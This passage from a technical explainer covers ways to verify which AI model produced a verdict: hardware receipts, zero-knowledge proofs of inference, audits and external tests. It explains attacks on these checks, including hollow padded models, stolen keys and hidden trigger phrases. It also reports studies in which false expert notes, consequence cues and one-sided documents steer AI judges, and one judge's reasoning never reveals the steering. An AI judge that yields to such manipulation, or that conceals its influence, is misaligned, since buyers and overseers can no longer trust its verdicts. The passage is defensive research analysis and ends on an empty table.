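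In the paper's reference design, the encrypted weights are kept in ordinary storage. When the enclave starts, it sends its evidence and a temporary public key to a key-management service. The service checks the evidence, uses the public key to encrypt the key for the weights, and sends the encrypted key back. The enclave can then decrypt the weights and load the model. A user can protect a prompt in much the same way.

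All the parties need to inspect the enclave's program because it handles everyone's secrets, so the program can't contain secrets itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make it a generic loader that works with many models. This is sensible for confidentiality, but the measurement identifies only the loader, not the weights. A seller could replace a strict reviewer model with a lenient one without changing the measurement.

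A builder can adapt the design by having the loader hash the decrypted weights and put the result in a measurement register or in each receipt. Alternatively, the builder can write the expected hash into the program, which then loads only weights that match. Both options keep the weights secret. The second makes checking simpler because the program's measurement also identifies the model, but every new model needs a new measurement.

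NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* has similar aims to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper. It describes a system that releases a model's decryption key only after the hardware's evidence passes inspection, so that the server operator can't steal the model or read the data. Cohere's service is also mainly meant to protect customers' data, although its checks do cover the software that runs the model.

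Tsyrulnikov's receipt is meant for someone, such as an auditor, who wants to know afterwards what produced an answer. The certificate schemes that link a model's test score to its later outputs are meant for the same kind of reader. A builder who starts from a privacy product will usually have to add the model's hash and the signed answer.

### What the hardware costs

Confidential mode slows a GPU server down, but published figures for the slowdown vary a lot. NVIDIA's own figures, for a large Qwen model on its B300 GPUs, are at the low end. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has its own interest in the technology doing well. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) tested the older H100 in *Confidential LLM Inference*, a study from ETH Zurich. Wang, Waqas and Smith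 (2026), who work at Anonym, part of Mozilla, also tested the H100 in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*.

| Source | GPU | Throughput lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (the vendor's own figures) | B300 | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | B200 | about 1% to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, one GPU with standard software | B200 | 34% to 39% |
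| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4% to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% |

Wang and colleagues report their two results as drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the slower, confidential speed. The table divides by normal speed, as the other sources appear to. In Wang and colleagues' study, the wait for an answer to begin also grew, by 21.8% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 27.8% with a 30-billion-parameter one.

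Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown to communication between the CPU and GPU. The GPU calculates about as fast as before, but each command from the CPU takes roughly 12 microseconds longer because it travels over an encrypted path. With standard software, the GPU also sits idle after each token while the CPU copies the result back. Bundling commands and moving the copying to a separate thread removed nearly all of the slowdown on a single GPU. That may explain part of the gap between the two H100 studies, though Wang and colleagues didn't collect the data to confirm it.

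When several GPUs share a model, they must also encrypt their traffic with one another, which adds overhead that software can't remove. Most of this overhead occurs while the model reads the prompt. In one test on eight GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of 14.4% for 256-token answers and 1.1% for 2,048-token answers.

Our reviewer reads a whole file and writes one word, so it would fall at the high-overhead end of that range or beyond it. A seller would have less overhead with a model that fits on one GPU. On one GPU with tuned software, the median loss over ten combinations of input and output length was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. Reviewing many products at once should also reduce the overhead. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on the H200, as on the H100, the overhead is high for small batches and short inputs and shrinks as they grow.

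Asad and Grunseid's figures are for a server that is already running, and exclude the time for attestation and for starting the confidential machine. A receipt adds two hashes and a signature to each verdict, which should be negligible compared with running the model. Even the 39% loss is small compared with the roughly 48-fold overhead of the enclave audit described earlier, which ran without a GPU.

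### Common faults

Sometimes nobody outside the seller's company can reproduce the reference value. The buyer can then confirm that the measurement matches a published number, but not which program the number represents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic appear to prefer fixing this with a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical program. Cohere says it builds its image this way.

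The certified pass rates don't remove the need to read the program's source code. A seller could hide a rule in the program that passes any file containing a certain phrase. The certifier's 400 test files wouldn't contain the phrase, so the test would still show 86 passes among 200 bad products. The seller could then add the phrase to the file of every bad product it sells, and all of them would pass. Someone reading the source code might find the rule.

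A measurement can also leave out the weights, as happens when the measured program is a generic loader. The buyer's software should refuse any receipt whose model hash isn't the certified one, and someone has to check in the source code that the program computes this hash from the weights it runs. Tsyrulnikov adds that even a correctly computed hash identifies only the stored files. If the program compresses the weights after loading them, the model may give slightly different answers from those the certifier saw in testing.

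Engineers use debug mode to look inside a TEE during development. A seller who left it on could read the signing key and issue any receipts they liked, and the hardware would still produce genuine evidence. That evidence records whether debug mode is on, so the protection depends on the verifier checking the setting. Cohere's checks cover both the CPU and the GPU.

Evidence can also come from outdated software. Suppose researchers find a flaw in an old version of the reviewer's program that lets the host take its signing key. If the old measurement is still on the buyer's approved list, the seller can run that version and take the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the equivalent attack on decryption keys, which they call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The certifier has to withdraw the old reference value, and the verifier should also reject processors whose firmware is out of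 date.

After a value is withdrawn, the buyer has to decide whether to keep trusting receipts signed before anyone knew of the flaw. The program itself writes the time in each receipt, so a seller with a stolen key can backdate new receipts to before the flaw was known. A nonce doesn't help a later reader, since it shows freshness only to the person who chose it. Tsyrulnikov suggests submitting each receipt to an independent log that adds its own timestamp. The buyer could then keep relying on receipts logged before the flaw became known, unless the seller had found it first.

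## Proving inference with zero-knowledge proofs, and cheaper checks

A hardware receipt is convincing only while the signing key stays inside the TEE. A zero-knowledge proof of inference relies on arithmetic that the buyer's software checks, not on a signing key. The check fails for a false statement even if the seller controls every machine involved.

### The statement the seller proves

The proof concerns an equation:

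y = f(W, x)

Here f is the model's public architecture (the layout of its layers and operations), W is its weights, x is the text it reads and y is its output. For our reviewer, x is the system prompt plus the product file, and y is "pass" or "fail". The seller keeps W secret but publishes a cryptographic commitment to it. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) explains that a valid proof then establishes that some set of weights matches the commitment and makes f produce y from x.

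To prove a "pass" for one of the 40 products the reviewer fails, the seller would therefore have to break the cryptography.

The equation has no term for the date, the number of attempts or the origin of the product file. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes computational integrity (the output really came from running the program on the input) from data integrity (the program fetched its data from the right source). A proof of inference provides only computational integrity. The seller may also run a filter that turns some fails into passes after the model has answered. The proof covers that filter only if the builder included it in f.

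### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, or about 69 billion for n = 4,096. A proof that required the buyer to repeat that work would be useless to a buyer with a laptop.

The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a way to check a matrix product with much less computation than multiplying the matrices. To check a claim that C = AB, the checker does the following:

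1. Pick a list r of n random numbers.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r and compare the two answers.

Each of the three products takes n² multiplications, so the whole check takes 3n², or about 50 million for n = 4,096.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (1, 3), both A(Br) and Cr equal (85, 193). If a cheat changes the 50 to 51, Cr becomes (85, 196) and the check fails. The altered product would have passed only if the second number in r had been 0. In general, if each number in r has p equally likely values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) mentions that halo2, a common proof system, uses 256-bit numbers, which makes p about 10⁷⁷.

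Freivalds' check requires the checker to have all of A, B and C, but the buyer mustn't see the weights. Many proof systems therefore use a related method, the sumcheck protocol, in which the buyer needs only one number derived from each matrix.

For example, the top-left entry of C is 19, which is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7. The seller takes the line a(z) = 1 + z, which equals 1 at z = 0 and 2 at z = 1, and the line b(z) = 5 + 2z, which equals 5 at z = 0 and 7 at z = 1. The seller multiplies them to get q(z) = 5 + 7z + 2z² and sends q to the buyer. The buyer checks that q(0) + q(1) = 5 + 14 = 19, picks a random z, say 10, and asks for a(10) and b(10). These are 11 and 25, and their product, 275, matches q(10).

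A seller who claimed 20 instead of 19 would have to send a different quadratic. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so checking at a random z almost certainly exposes the lie, provided the seller can't also lie about a(10) and b(10). To prevent that, the seller uses a polynomial commitment, which commits it to the weights and lets it reveal a value such as a(10) and prove that value correct without revealing the weights.

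Longer sums take more rounds. Each round uses a new random number and halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. The buyer can also check a random combination of all the entries in C at once instead of one by one.

### From one product to a whole model

*zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes how systems extend this to a whole network. The buyer starts from the claimed output. Sumcheck reduces the claim about the last layer to a claim about the layer before it, and so on back to the input, which the buyer knows.

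1. The seller commits to the weights, once per model.
2. It translates the model into arithmetic on whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where any result of p or more wraps around. Mathematicians call this a finite field. Fractions become whole numbers with a scale factor, so 0.37 might become 37 with a scale of 100.
3. It runs the model on the input and keeps the intermediate values.
4. It proves the matrix products by sumcheck.
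5. It proves the remaining operations with lookup tables.
6. It compresses the result into a proof that the buyer can check alone.

The lookup tables are necessary because some steps are neither additions nor multiplications. Softmax, which turns raw scores into proportions that add up to 1, uses exponentials. Normalisation, which rescales the values between layers, uses square roots. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) puts each of these functions in a public table with 65,536 entries, and the seller proves that every input-output pair it used appears in the table. Division needs no table, because the seller can prove a / b = c by proving a = b × c. In Wang's tests, the tables changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001.

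To compress the proof, the seller first removes the back-and-forth with the buyer. It derives the random numbers the buyer would have sent by hashing everything it has sent so far. The seller can't choose these numbers to suit itself, because any change to the proof changes the hash. A buyer can then check the finished proof a week later without contacting the seller, which a short-lived hardware token doesn't allow. Chen and colleagues also combine many small proofs into one, so the buyer has less to download and check.

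Some cryptographic proofs still require trust in people. Chen and colleagues use a commitment scheme whose public parameters come from a secret number that nobody should keep. A group generates the parameters together, and nobody can recover the secret as long as at least one member is honest. A buyer who thinks the whole group might have colluded has reason to doubt the proofs. Wang uses a scheme that doesn't need this setup, though a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break it.

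### What a proof costs

Proving an inference takes far more computation than the inference itself. The 2024 system zkLLM was an early milestone. According to Gong and colleagues, it produces a proof of about 200 kilobytes for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes.

zkLLM handles only language models. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that general-purpose systems could take hundreds of hours to prove one inference of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Their own system, ZKTorch, breaks any model into a small set of standard operations, each with its own efficient proof, and covers 61 kinds of layer. They report proving up to 6 times faster than a general-purpose system and proofs at least 3 times smaller than those of specialised ones.

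Wang's figures for NanoZK include both measurements and projections. Wang ran NanoZK on a single processor without a GPU. The largest complete transformer block tested (one of the repeated units that make up a language model) took 94 seconds to prove. It had a width of 128, meaning it represents each token with 128 numbers. Proving only the attention part, which relates tokens to one another, took 184 seconds at width 256, and checking that proof took 3.4 seconds. GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, has a width of 768, so each of its blocks has 36 times as many weights as the largest complete block Wang measured. For that size, Wang projects 68 seconds per block on a GPU, or about 14 minutes for all 12 blocks.

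NanoZK proves each layer's computation separately and links the proofs with a chain of hashes. An auditor short of time can check only the layers that most affect the output, but a seller who knows which layers will go unchecked can cheat in those. Wang therefore presents partial checking as a way to save effort and says full assurance requires checking every layer.

Sanjaya and colleagues also split the model into parts, but they do it so that many processor cores can work at once. They first measured an existing system, zkGPT, on a 192-core machine. GPT-2 took 94.55 milliseconds to answer a 64-token input, and the proof took 147.7 seconds, roughly 1,560 times as long. Gong and colleagues report about 25 seconds for zkGPT, so proving times evidently depend a lot on the set-up. Splitting the work made proving up to 6.84 times faster. Even if that speedup applied to the 64-token run, the proof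 would take about 22 seconds.

Two announcements in 2026 claimed results for much larger models. In the first, on 11 August, the start-up Attestable said that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been considered impossible and that it had solved the problem. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* compares the launch with the company's technical post. The post reports 53 to 77 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, a 31-billion-parameter model, on one H100, with a check that takes 157 to 648 milliseconds, and labels these figures alpha results. As of 12 August, Attestable had not named its proof system or published anything that would let an outsider repeat the test. In November, Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reported Anthropic's observation that Attestable still had no public code. The claim may be true, but nobody outside the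 company appears to have reproduced it.

The second announcement, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), introduces FlashProve, an open-source research prototype that Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes in more detail. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. On one H100, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second, so a 1,024-token request takes a little over 9 seconds. One 39-minute commitment to the weights covers about 16 million requests. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic, an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

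| System and model | Proving speed | Proof size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes | About 200 KB | As reported by Gong and colleagues |
| NanoZK, one block of width 128 | 94 seconds | 5.7 KB | Measured by Wang |
| NanoZK, GPT-2 Small | About 14 minutes | About 83 KB | Time projected by Wang |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | 53 to 77 tokens per second | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB | Company's claim, via noze |
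| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | About 110 tokens per second | 18.78 MB | Anthropic's test, via Help Net Security |

As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. FlashProve makes that claim hard to defend, but it uses about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving software running the same model, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

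Whether that is too much depends on what the verdict is worth. If reading one product file costs our seller a tenth of a cent in GPU time, a proof costs seven to nine cents. That would be too expensive for a chat service but negligible for a seller of industrial machinery, who needs proofs only for verdicts it shows to buyers. The buyer downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once and an 18.78 MB proof for each verdict. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

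FlashProve is well suited to checking one-word verdicts. Its main benchmark checked one generated token per request, as Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. But FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens of context, so a 2,000-token product file wouldn't fit. It also works only with mixture-of-experts models, such as Maverick, which use a fraction of their weights for each token. Anthropic doesn't maintain the code and has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

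The buyer also relies on the software that checks the proof. FlashProve's team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that its protocol accepts only true statements. The team also wrote two verifiers, one in Lean and a faster one in C++. Both gave the same result on every test proof, but the formal guarantee doesn't extend to the C++ version. Anthropic also warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code might not match exactly. A buyer could sensibly use the C++ verifier day to day and the Lean one in a dispute.

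### A valid proof about a hollow model

The seller could advertise a reviewer with 70 billion parameters, commit to its weights and attach a valid proof to every verdict. Gong and colleagues show why this would not establish that a capable model read each file.

The proof shows that some weights match the commitment and satisfy the equation, but the seller chose those weights. Gong and colleagues construct weights that fill a large architecture but compute only what a small model would. Some layers pass their input along unchanged, and in others most of the width carries no information. The seller can then compute its answers with the small model and still produce valid proofs for the large one. The buyer can't detect this by comparing proofs, because the proofs for a padded model and a genuinely large one are both consistent with the declared architecture.

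Gong and colleagues stress that the cryptography isn't at fault. The equation is true, and the seller can't change the weights after committing to them. The mistake is to read a proof about an equation as a statement about effort or quality. They quote two cryptocurrency companies' reference pages, which encourage this mistake by saying that such proofs confirm a model's size.

In our example, the hollow reviewer might pass all the good products and 80% of the bad ones. A product with a valid "pass" would then have only a 35% chance of being good. The seller could mislead the buyer even more simply by committing to weights that answer "pass" to everything, and every proof would still be valid.

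The remedy is to tie the commitment to a certified model. The certificate lists the commitment alongside the pass rates, and the buyer's software rejects any proof that uses a different commitment. Gong and colleagues limit their attack to cases where nobody compares the secret weights with a reference, so it does not cover a buyer with such a certificate.

With this link in place, the size of the model matters much less. If the certifier finds that a hollow reviewer passes all good products and 36% of bad ones, the buyer can rely on those rates as much as on a genuinely large model's. But a small model may be easier to fool with a well-written file, so the certifier's test should include some.

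The hash of a weights file is different from the commitment inside a proof system, which is usually computed from weights that the seller has rounded to integers. The certifier therefore needs to compute the commitment from the weights it tested, or check someone else's computation. FlashProve's set-up has to be repeated after about 16 million requests. If that produces a new commitment, the certifier has to vouch for it too.

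### Rounding and random seeds

Models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds after each step. But proof systems need exact integers. FlashProve proves statements about an integer version of Maverick with 4-bit weights, and Attestable also rounds its matrix multiplications to integers. A proof may therefore cover a slightly different model from the one customers use.

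The difference shows up quickly in long answers. Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies generated by ordinary floating-point software matched the integer model's preferred token at every position. These mismatches don't mean that anyone substituted a model. If two versions agreed on 99% of tokens, independently at each position, they would produce the same 200-token reply only about 13% of the time, but the same one-word verdict 99% of the time.

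FlashProve offers a looser rule that accepts some departures from the preferred token. Ordinary replies pass more easily under this rule, but it gives weaker assurance because a seller could use the same leeway to steer an answer. Our seller would do better to produce the real verdicts with the integer model and have the certifier test that version. Otherwise, even small differences could matter. For example, if rounding turns 2 of every 100 verdicts on bad products from fail to pass, the pass rate on bad products rises from 43% to 45%, and the buyer's belief that a product is good after it passes drops from 49.9% to 48.8%.

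Sampling needs a similar fix, because the same weights and input can yield different outputs. Gong and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to make the random seed an input. The equation becomes y = f(W, x, s), where the provider has published a commitment to the seed s. Someone has to set s before the seller can see which seeds produce a pass.

FlashProve avoids the issue by requiring deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. Our seller need not lose any sales as a result, because the 3/7 reviewer can decide by how fluent the descriptions are instead of at random.

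### Rerunning the model

If an auditor has the certified weights, the simplest check is to run the model again on the same file. This takes about as much compute as the original run. The seller has to let the auditor use the weights, though, and the buyer has to trust the auditor.

Honest reruns don't always match exactly, because the order of additions affects the rounding in floating-point arithmetic. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. GPUs add numbers in different orders depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together. This usually doesn't change the text, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

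An auditor can therefore compare numbers inside the model instead of the final text. When the seller runs the reviewer, it saves a compact fingerprint of some intermediate values. The auditor later runs the same text through the certified weights and checks that the values agree within a tolerance. Because the text already exists, the auditor can process all its tokens at once, which is faster than generating them one by one.

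The tolerance has to be loose enough to allow for differences between machines running the same model, and tight enough to catch a different model. A seller might find a slightly altered model that stays within the tolerance but passes a few more borderline products. Integer arithmetic avoids this problem because every honest run gives exactly the same result.

An auditor can check a seller by rerunning only some of its verdicts. The seller in the background example runs the 3/7 reviewer but overrides it in one case out of ten. Out of 100 products, the seller passes 64, 4 of them falsely. If an auditor reruns passes at random, each rerun has a 6.25% chance of exposing the seller, and 47 reruns have a 95% chance of catching at least one false pass.

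This can deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. It helps a single buyer less, because the auditor may never check that buyer's product. The seller must also record all its verdicts before it learns which ones the auditor will check, or it could correct the false ones in time.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* proposes another check that needs little computation. It builds on methods that let a server run a model without seeing the user's text, and adds a few tokens of computation to verify the work. Presumably this works because the test tokens can't be distinguished from the others without reading the text. The method would suit a customer sending private prompts to a cloud service, but it is poorly suited to our seller, who already knows what is in the product file.

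### Testing the service from outside

Some checks require no cooperation from the provider. A customer sends questions and looks for signs that the answers came from the wrong model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several such methods on a realistic substitution, in which a provider saves money by replacing a model with a quantised copy (one with weights rounded to fewer bits).

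Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell the output of four models from that of their quantised copies, using 10,000 training samples per version. Accuracy ranged from about 49% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Earlier work with the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% between unrelated models and about 80% between larger and smaller models of the same series. These classifiers can therefore detect a swap to an unrelated model, and often to a different size of the same model, but not to a quantised copy.

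Asking the model to identify itself works no better. Answers about the model's family were usually correct, but answers about its size or quantisation were correct less than 5% of the time. A provider can also add a system prompt instructing the model to give a different name.

The most principled method they tried is a model equality test. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. The tester then measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the sets by counting the positions where two answers have the same token. Finally, the tester shuffles the two sets together many times to see how large a difference arises by chance.

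For smaller models, this test usually detected a quantised copy about 5% of the time and never as much as 20%. The test was set to raise false alarms 5% of the time, so a 5% detection rate is no better than chance. It did better on larger models, but a provider can weaken it by using the quantised copy for only some requests. A provider can also recognise likely test questions and send only those to the real model.

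Cai and colleagues found that log probabilities, the scores a model assigns to its possible next tokens, give stronger evidence than text. But in March 2025, some providers didn't reveal them, including Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock service.

Our reviewer answers with a single word, which carries very little information. Suppose a tester knows only that the certified reviewer passes 43% of bad products and wants to find out whether the seller has switched to one that passes 50%. The tester would need about 400 products known to be bad to have an 80% chance of detecting the switch at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, the result would apply to the service as a whole and wouldn't show which reviewer judged a particular product.

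### Choosing a method

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use, on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. But Ansari considers resistance to adversaries separately, and rates none of the twenty as adequate against a state-level operator with advanced capabilities. A buyer should make the same distinction when a seller describes its method as production-ready.

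A seller can also combine hardware receipts with zero-knowledge proofs. Receipts add little enough overhead to issue with every verdict. Because a deterministic model gives the same answer each time, the seller can produce a proof later if a buyer disputes a verdict. The reviewer has to run in integer arithmetic from the beginning, and the receipt and the proof have to refer to the same certified weights.

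The table leaves out the reviewer's pass rates, which the buyer has to get from the certificate whichever method the seller uses.

| Method | What the buyer has to assume | Cost | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware with a signed receipt | The chips are sound, their makers' keys are safe and someone has read the program | About 1% to 39% of throughput in published GPU tests | That nobody has extracted the signing key |
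| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the verifying software are sound and, in some systems, someone in the set-up group was honest | 72 to 94 times the GPU time with FlashProve | When the model ran, and anything the builder left out of the equation |
| Rerunning a sample | The auditor is honest and has the certified weights | About one extra run per verdict checked | Verdicts outside the sample and changes within the tolerance |
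| Testing from outside | The provider can't recognise the tests | Often hundreds of queries | Which model produced any particular verdict |

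## Covering prompts, retrieved documents and context

A hardware receipt or a zero-knowledge proof can show that the certified reviewer processed a particular file and returned "pass". In the example, though, the seller wrote that file. Even without changing the reviewer, the seller may be able to get the verdict they want by changing its input.

### Which verdicts the seller can obtain

Let f be the attested pipeline, c the context it reads and w the state, which is either good or bad. Let C(w) be the set of contexts the seller can put in front of the reviewer when the state is w. The reports available to the seller in that state are

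M(w) = {f(c) : c in C(w)}

Attestation fixes f but leaves C(w) unchanged. Suppose the seller can write the same glowing description for a bad product as for a good one, at the same cost, so that C(good) = C(bad). Then M(good) = M(bad), and the seller can show any verdict for a bad product that it could show for a good one. The attested report is then cheap talk, however capable the model and however strong the proof. The same holds under random sampling, because the seller chooses among probabilities of a pass instead of among verdicts, but still has the same choices in both states.

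The report is hard evidence only to the extent that M(w) varies with w. Suppose the reviewer passes a product only if the file contains a certificate signed by an independent laboratory that signs only for good products. Then M(good) = {pass, fail}, because the seller can always leave the certificate out, and M(bad) = {fail}, so a pass proves that the product is good. If the reviewer instead relied only on the seller's description, C(w) would still differ between the states, but M(w) would not.

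Economists call this partial verifiability, meaning that what a party can say depends on the truth but isn't fully determined by it. Green and Laffont brought the idea into mechanism design in 1986. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) applies it to a sender who investigates privately, at no cost, before reporting. A sender who finds that the state is high with probability s can send any message in a set M(s). If M(s) contains only s, the sender has to report truthfully. If M(s) is the same for every s, the report is what economists call cheap talk.

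To prove news better than the receiver's starting belief, the sender needs a message that helps even when the receiver reads it as sceptically as possible. For our buyer, the most sceptical reading of a pass is that the product is the worst that could have received one. If the seller can steer any product to a pass, a buyer who reads it this way won't buy. Escudé shows that a sender who cannot prove better news can do no better than to learn nothing and convey nothing.

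When the sender can prove better news, the receiver learns exactly what the sender found, and making more findings provable works like giving the sender more commitment. If the sender can distinguish every finding from all worse ones, it gets the full-commitment outcome, which is 60 sales in our example. The receiver prefers that the sender be able to prove only that the state is certainly high. Our seller would then find out which products are good and sell those 30. A buyer who has a say in the reviewer's inputs should therefore ask for documents that only good products can have.

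### How much steering the buyer can tolerate

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Let s now be the share of bad products for which the seller can find some context that produces a pass, including those that would pass anyway. If all good products pass, s replaces the pass rate on bad products in the earlier formula, and after a pass the buyer believes the product is good with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7s). The buyer again stops buying once s exceeds 3/7, and at s = 0.6 the probability is 42%.

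However, a certifier can't measure s by counting passes on a fixed set of files, because s depends on how much effort the seller puts into each file. A safety margin in the certificate may offer little protection. If the certified reviewer passes 36 of every 100 bad products, a seller who can turn about 7 of the 64 fails (10.7%) into passes raises s to 3/7.

### How far context moves a fixed model

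Several experiments from 2026 kept the judged material fixed and varied only the text around it. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models whether pieces of code had a security flaw. One prompt credited the code to a principal security engineer and another to a newly hired junior developer. Other prompts changed the wording of the task or included the result of an earlier scan. Each cue had a reassuring form and an alarming one, and a susceptibility score reflected how much detections and false alarms changed between the two. The average score was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the earlier scan result and 18.4% for the code's credited author.

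Detections and false alarms moved together by nearly the same amount, so the cues mainly changed how readily a model raised an alarm and didn't make it better at finding flaws. A reassuring cue would probably make our reviewer more lenient with all products. Since the reviewer already passes nearly all the good ones, almost all the extra passes would go to bad ones.

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three models rate 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. Some system prompts included a sentence about what the ratings would mean for the model being evaluated. In the largest change among 72 comparisons, one judge's rate of flagging subtly harmful answers fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when the prompt stated that high scores would lead to wide deployment. Because this was the largest change, it probably overstates the usual effect. On the same benchmark, the rate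 for overtly harmful answers never changed by more than 5.3 percentage points. A keyword search of this judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments, so a buyer who read the reasoning would probably not notice the steering.

A reviewer that can check facts for itself can still be misled by a false statement in its context. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that judged whether another AI system had completed a task. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers added a false one-sentence note saying that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. Across five datasets, the note reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge got right without it. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then deferred to the expert and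 failed the work. Most reversals by the two Claude models tested followed this pattern, and reversals were more common when those models investigated more.

The note had the most effect in the system prompt or at the end of the user's message, and about half as much in the middle of the record under review. An instruction to distrust earlier verdicts cut one judge's reversal rate from 18% to 5%. Brown and colleagues consider this result optimistic because they wrote the instruction knowing what the note would look like.

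If those rates applied to a reviewer that passes 36% of bad products, the note would raise that share to 47.5% and lower the buyer's belief that a passed product is good to 47.4%. With the instruction in place, the figures would be 39.2% and 52.2%, and the buyer would buy. This is only an illustration. The 18% may overstate the effect of pushes towards pass, because it also includes pushes towards fail, which worked better on four of the five datasets. But a seller could increase the effect by testing many notes and using the most effective one.

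True statements can steer a model too. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) added factual documents that argued only one side to the collection a system retrieves from, then asked the system 210 contested questions. Two annotators examined 252 of the 588 added documents, and after review all 252 counted as one-sided but supported by their sources. The researchers scored the answers from −1 (all against) to +1 (all in favour). When the added documents made up an average of 18.9% of the pro-and-con material on a topic, the score was +0.373 with supporting documents and −0.325 with opposing ones. These questions have no agreed answer, so the result concerns slant rather than error, but a seller could benefit from either.

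The seller may not need much material. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers* (2026), when every document supplied contradicted a model's initial answer, DeepSeek-R1-8B abandoned that answer in 67.6% of cases with distinct documents and in 76.5% with paraphrases of a single document. Llama-3.1-70B did so in only 12.1% of cases with distinct documents. Models differ so much that a certifier should test the actual reviewer on files padded with repetition.

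### Hashing the context and fixing the prompt

A receipt already contains a hash of the request. The simplest remedy is for the program to compute that hash from the complete text the model reads, after adding the system prompt, retrieved passages and tool results. A hash of the user's request alone would not cover a false expert note that the seller's software added later.

A buyer who also has the text can reject a verdict if the context contains such a note. In effect, the buyer accepts only contexts in some approved set A, so the seller can use only verdicts it can get from contexts in both C(w) and A. If the seller can supply the same approved contexts in both states, the report is still cheap talk, even though the buyer has read the whole context.

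Some of the text may be confidential. The program can hash each part separately and sign the list of hashes, so that the seller can reveal the product file, for example, but keep a supplier's contract secret. The buyer then has to allow for the possibility that the hidden parts steered the report. Alternatively, the measured program can itself check the context against the buyer's rules and reject it if it breaks them.

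The certified pipeline already fixes the system prompt. Anyone can check a published prompt for loaded wording, and the certifier can read a secret one in private. But Brown and colleagues found that a note at the end of the user's message was also among the most effective at steering the model. A builder should therefore fix the template for that message too and confine the seller's text to a marked field, though that text can still steer the verdict.

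### Proving that a guardrail checked a private agent

Some developers won't show their prompts even to a certifier. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a developer can prove that its agent's answer went through a public guardrail, a program that checks or blocks what an agent does.

1. A public wrapper program that contains the guardrail starts in a TEE, and the hardware measures it.
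2. The developer loads its private agent into the wrapper as a secret input, which the measurement doesn't cover.
3. A user sends a request. The wrapper runs the agent and applies the guardrail to its answer and, if needed, its tool calls.
4. The hardware signs the wrapper's measurement together with a hash of the request and the answer, and the user checks them against the public source code and their own copy of the exchange.

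Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They tested it by tampering with a line of the guardrail's code (10 attempts), a random byte of the attestation (100) or the answer (100), and the checks caught every attempt. This confirms that the hashes and signatures work, but they didn't test a developer who leaves the guardrail's code unchanged and writes an agent that gets past it.

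| Task | Without TEE | With TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
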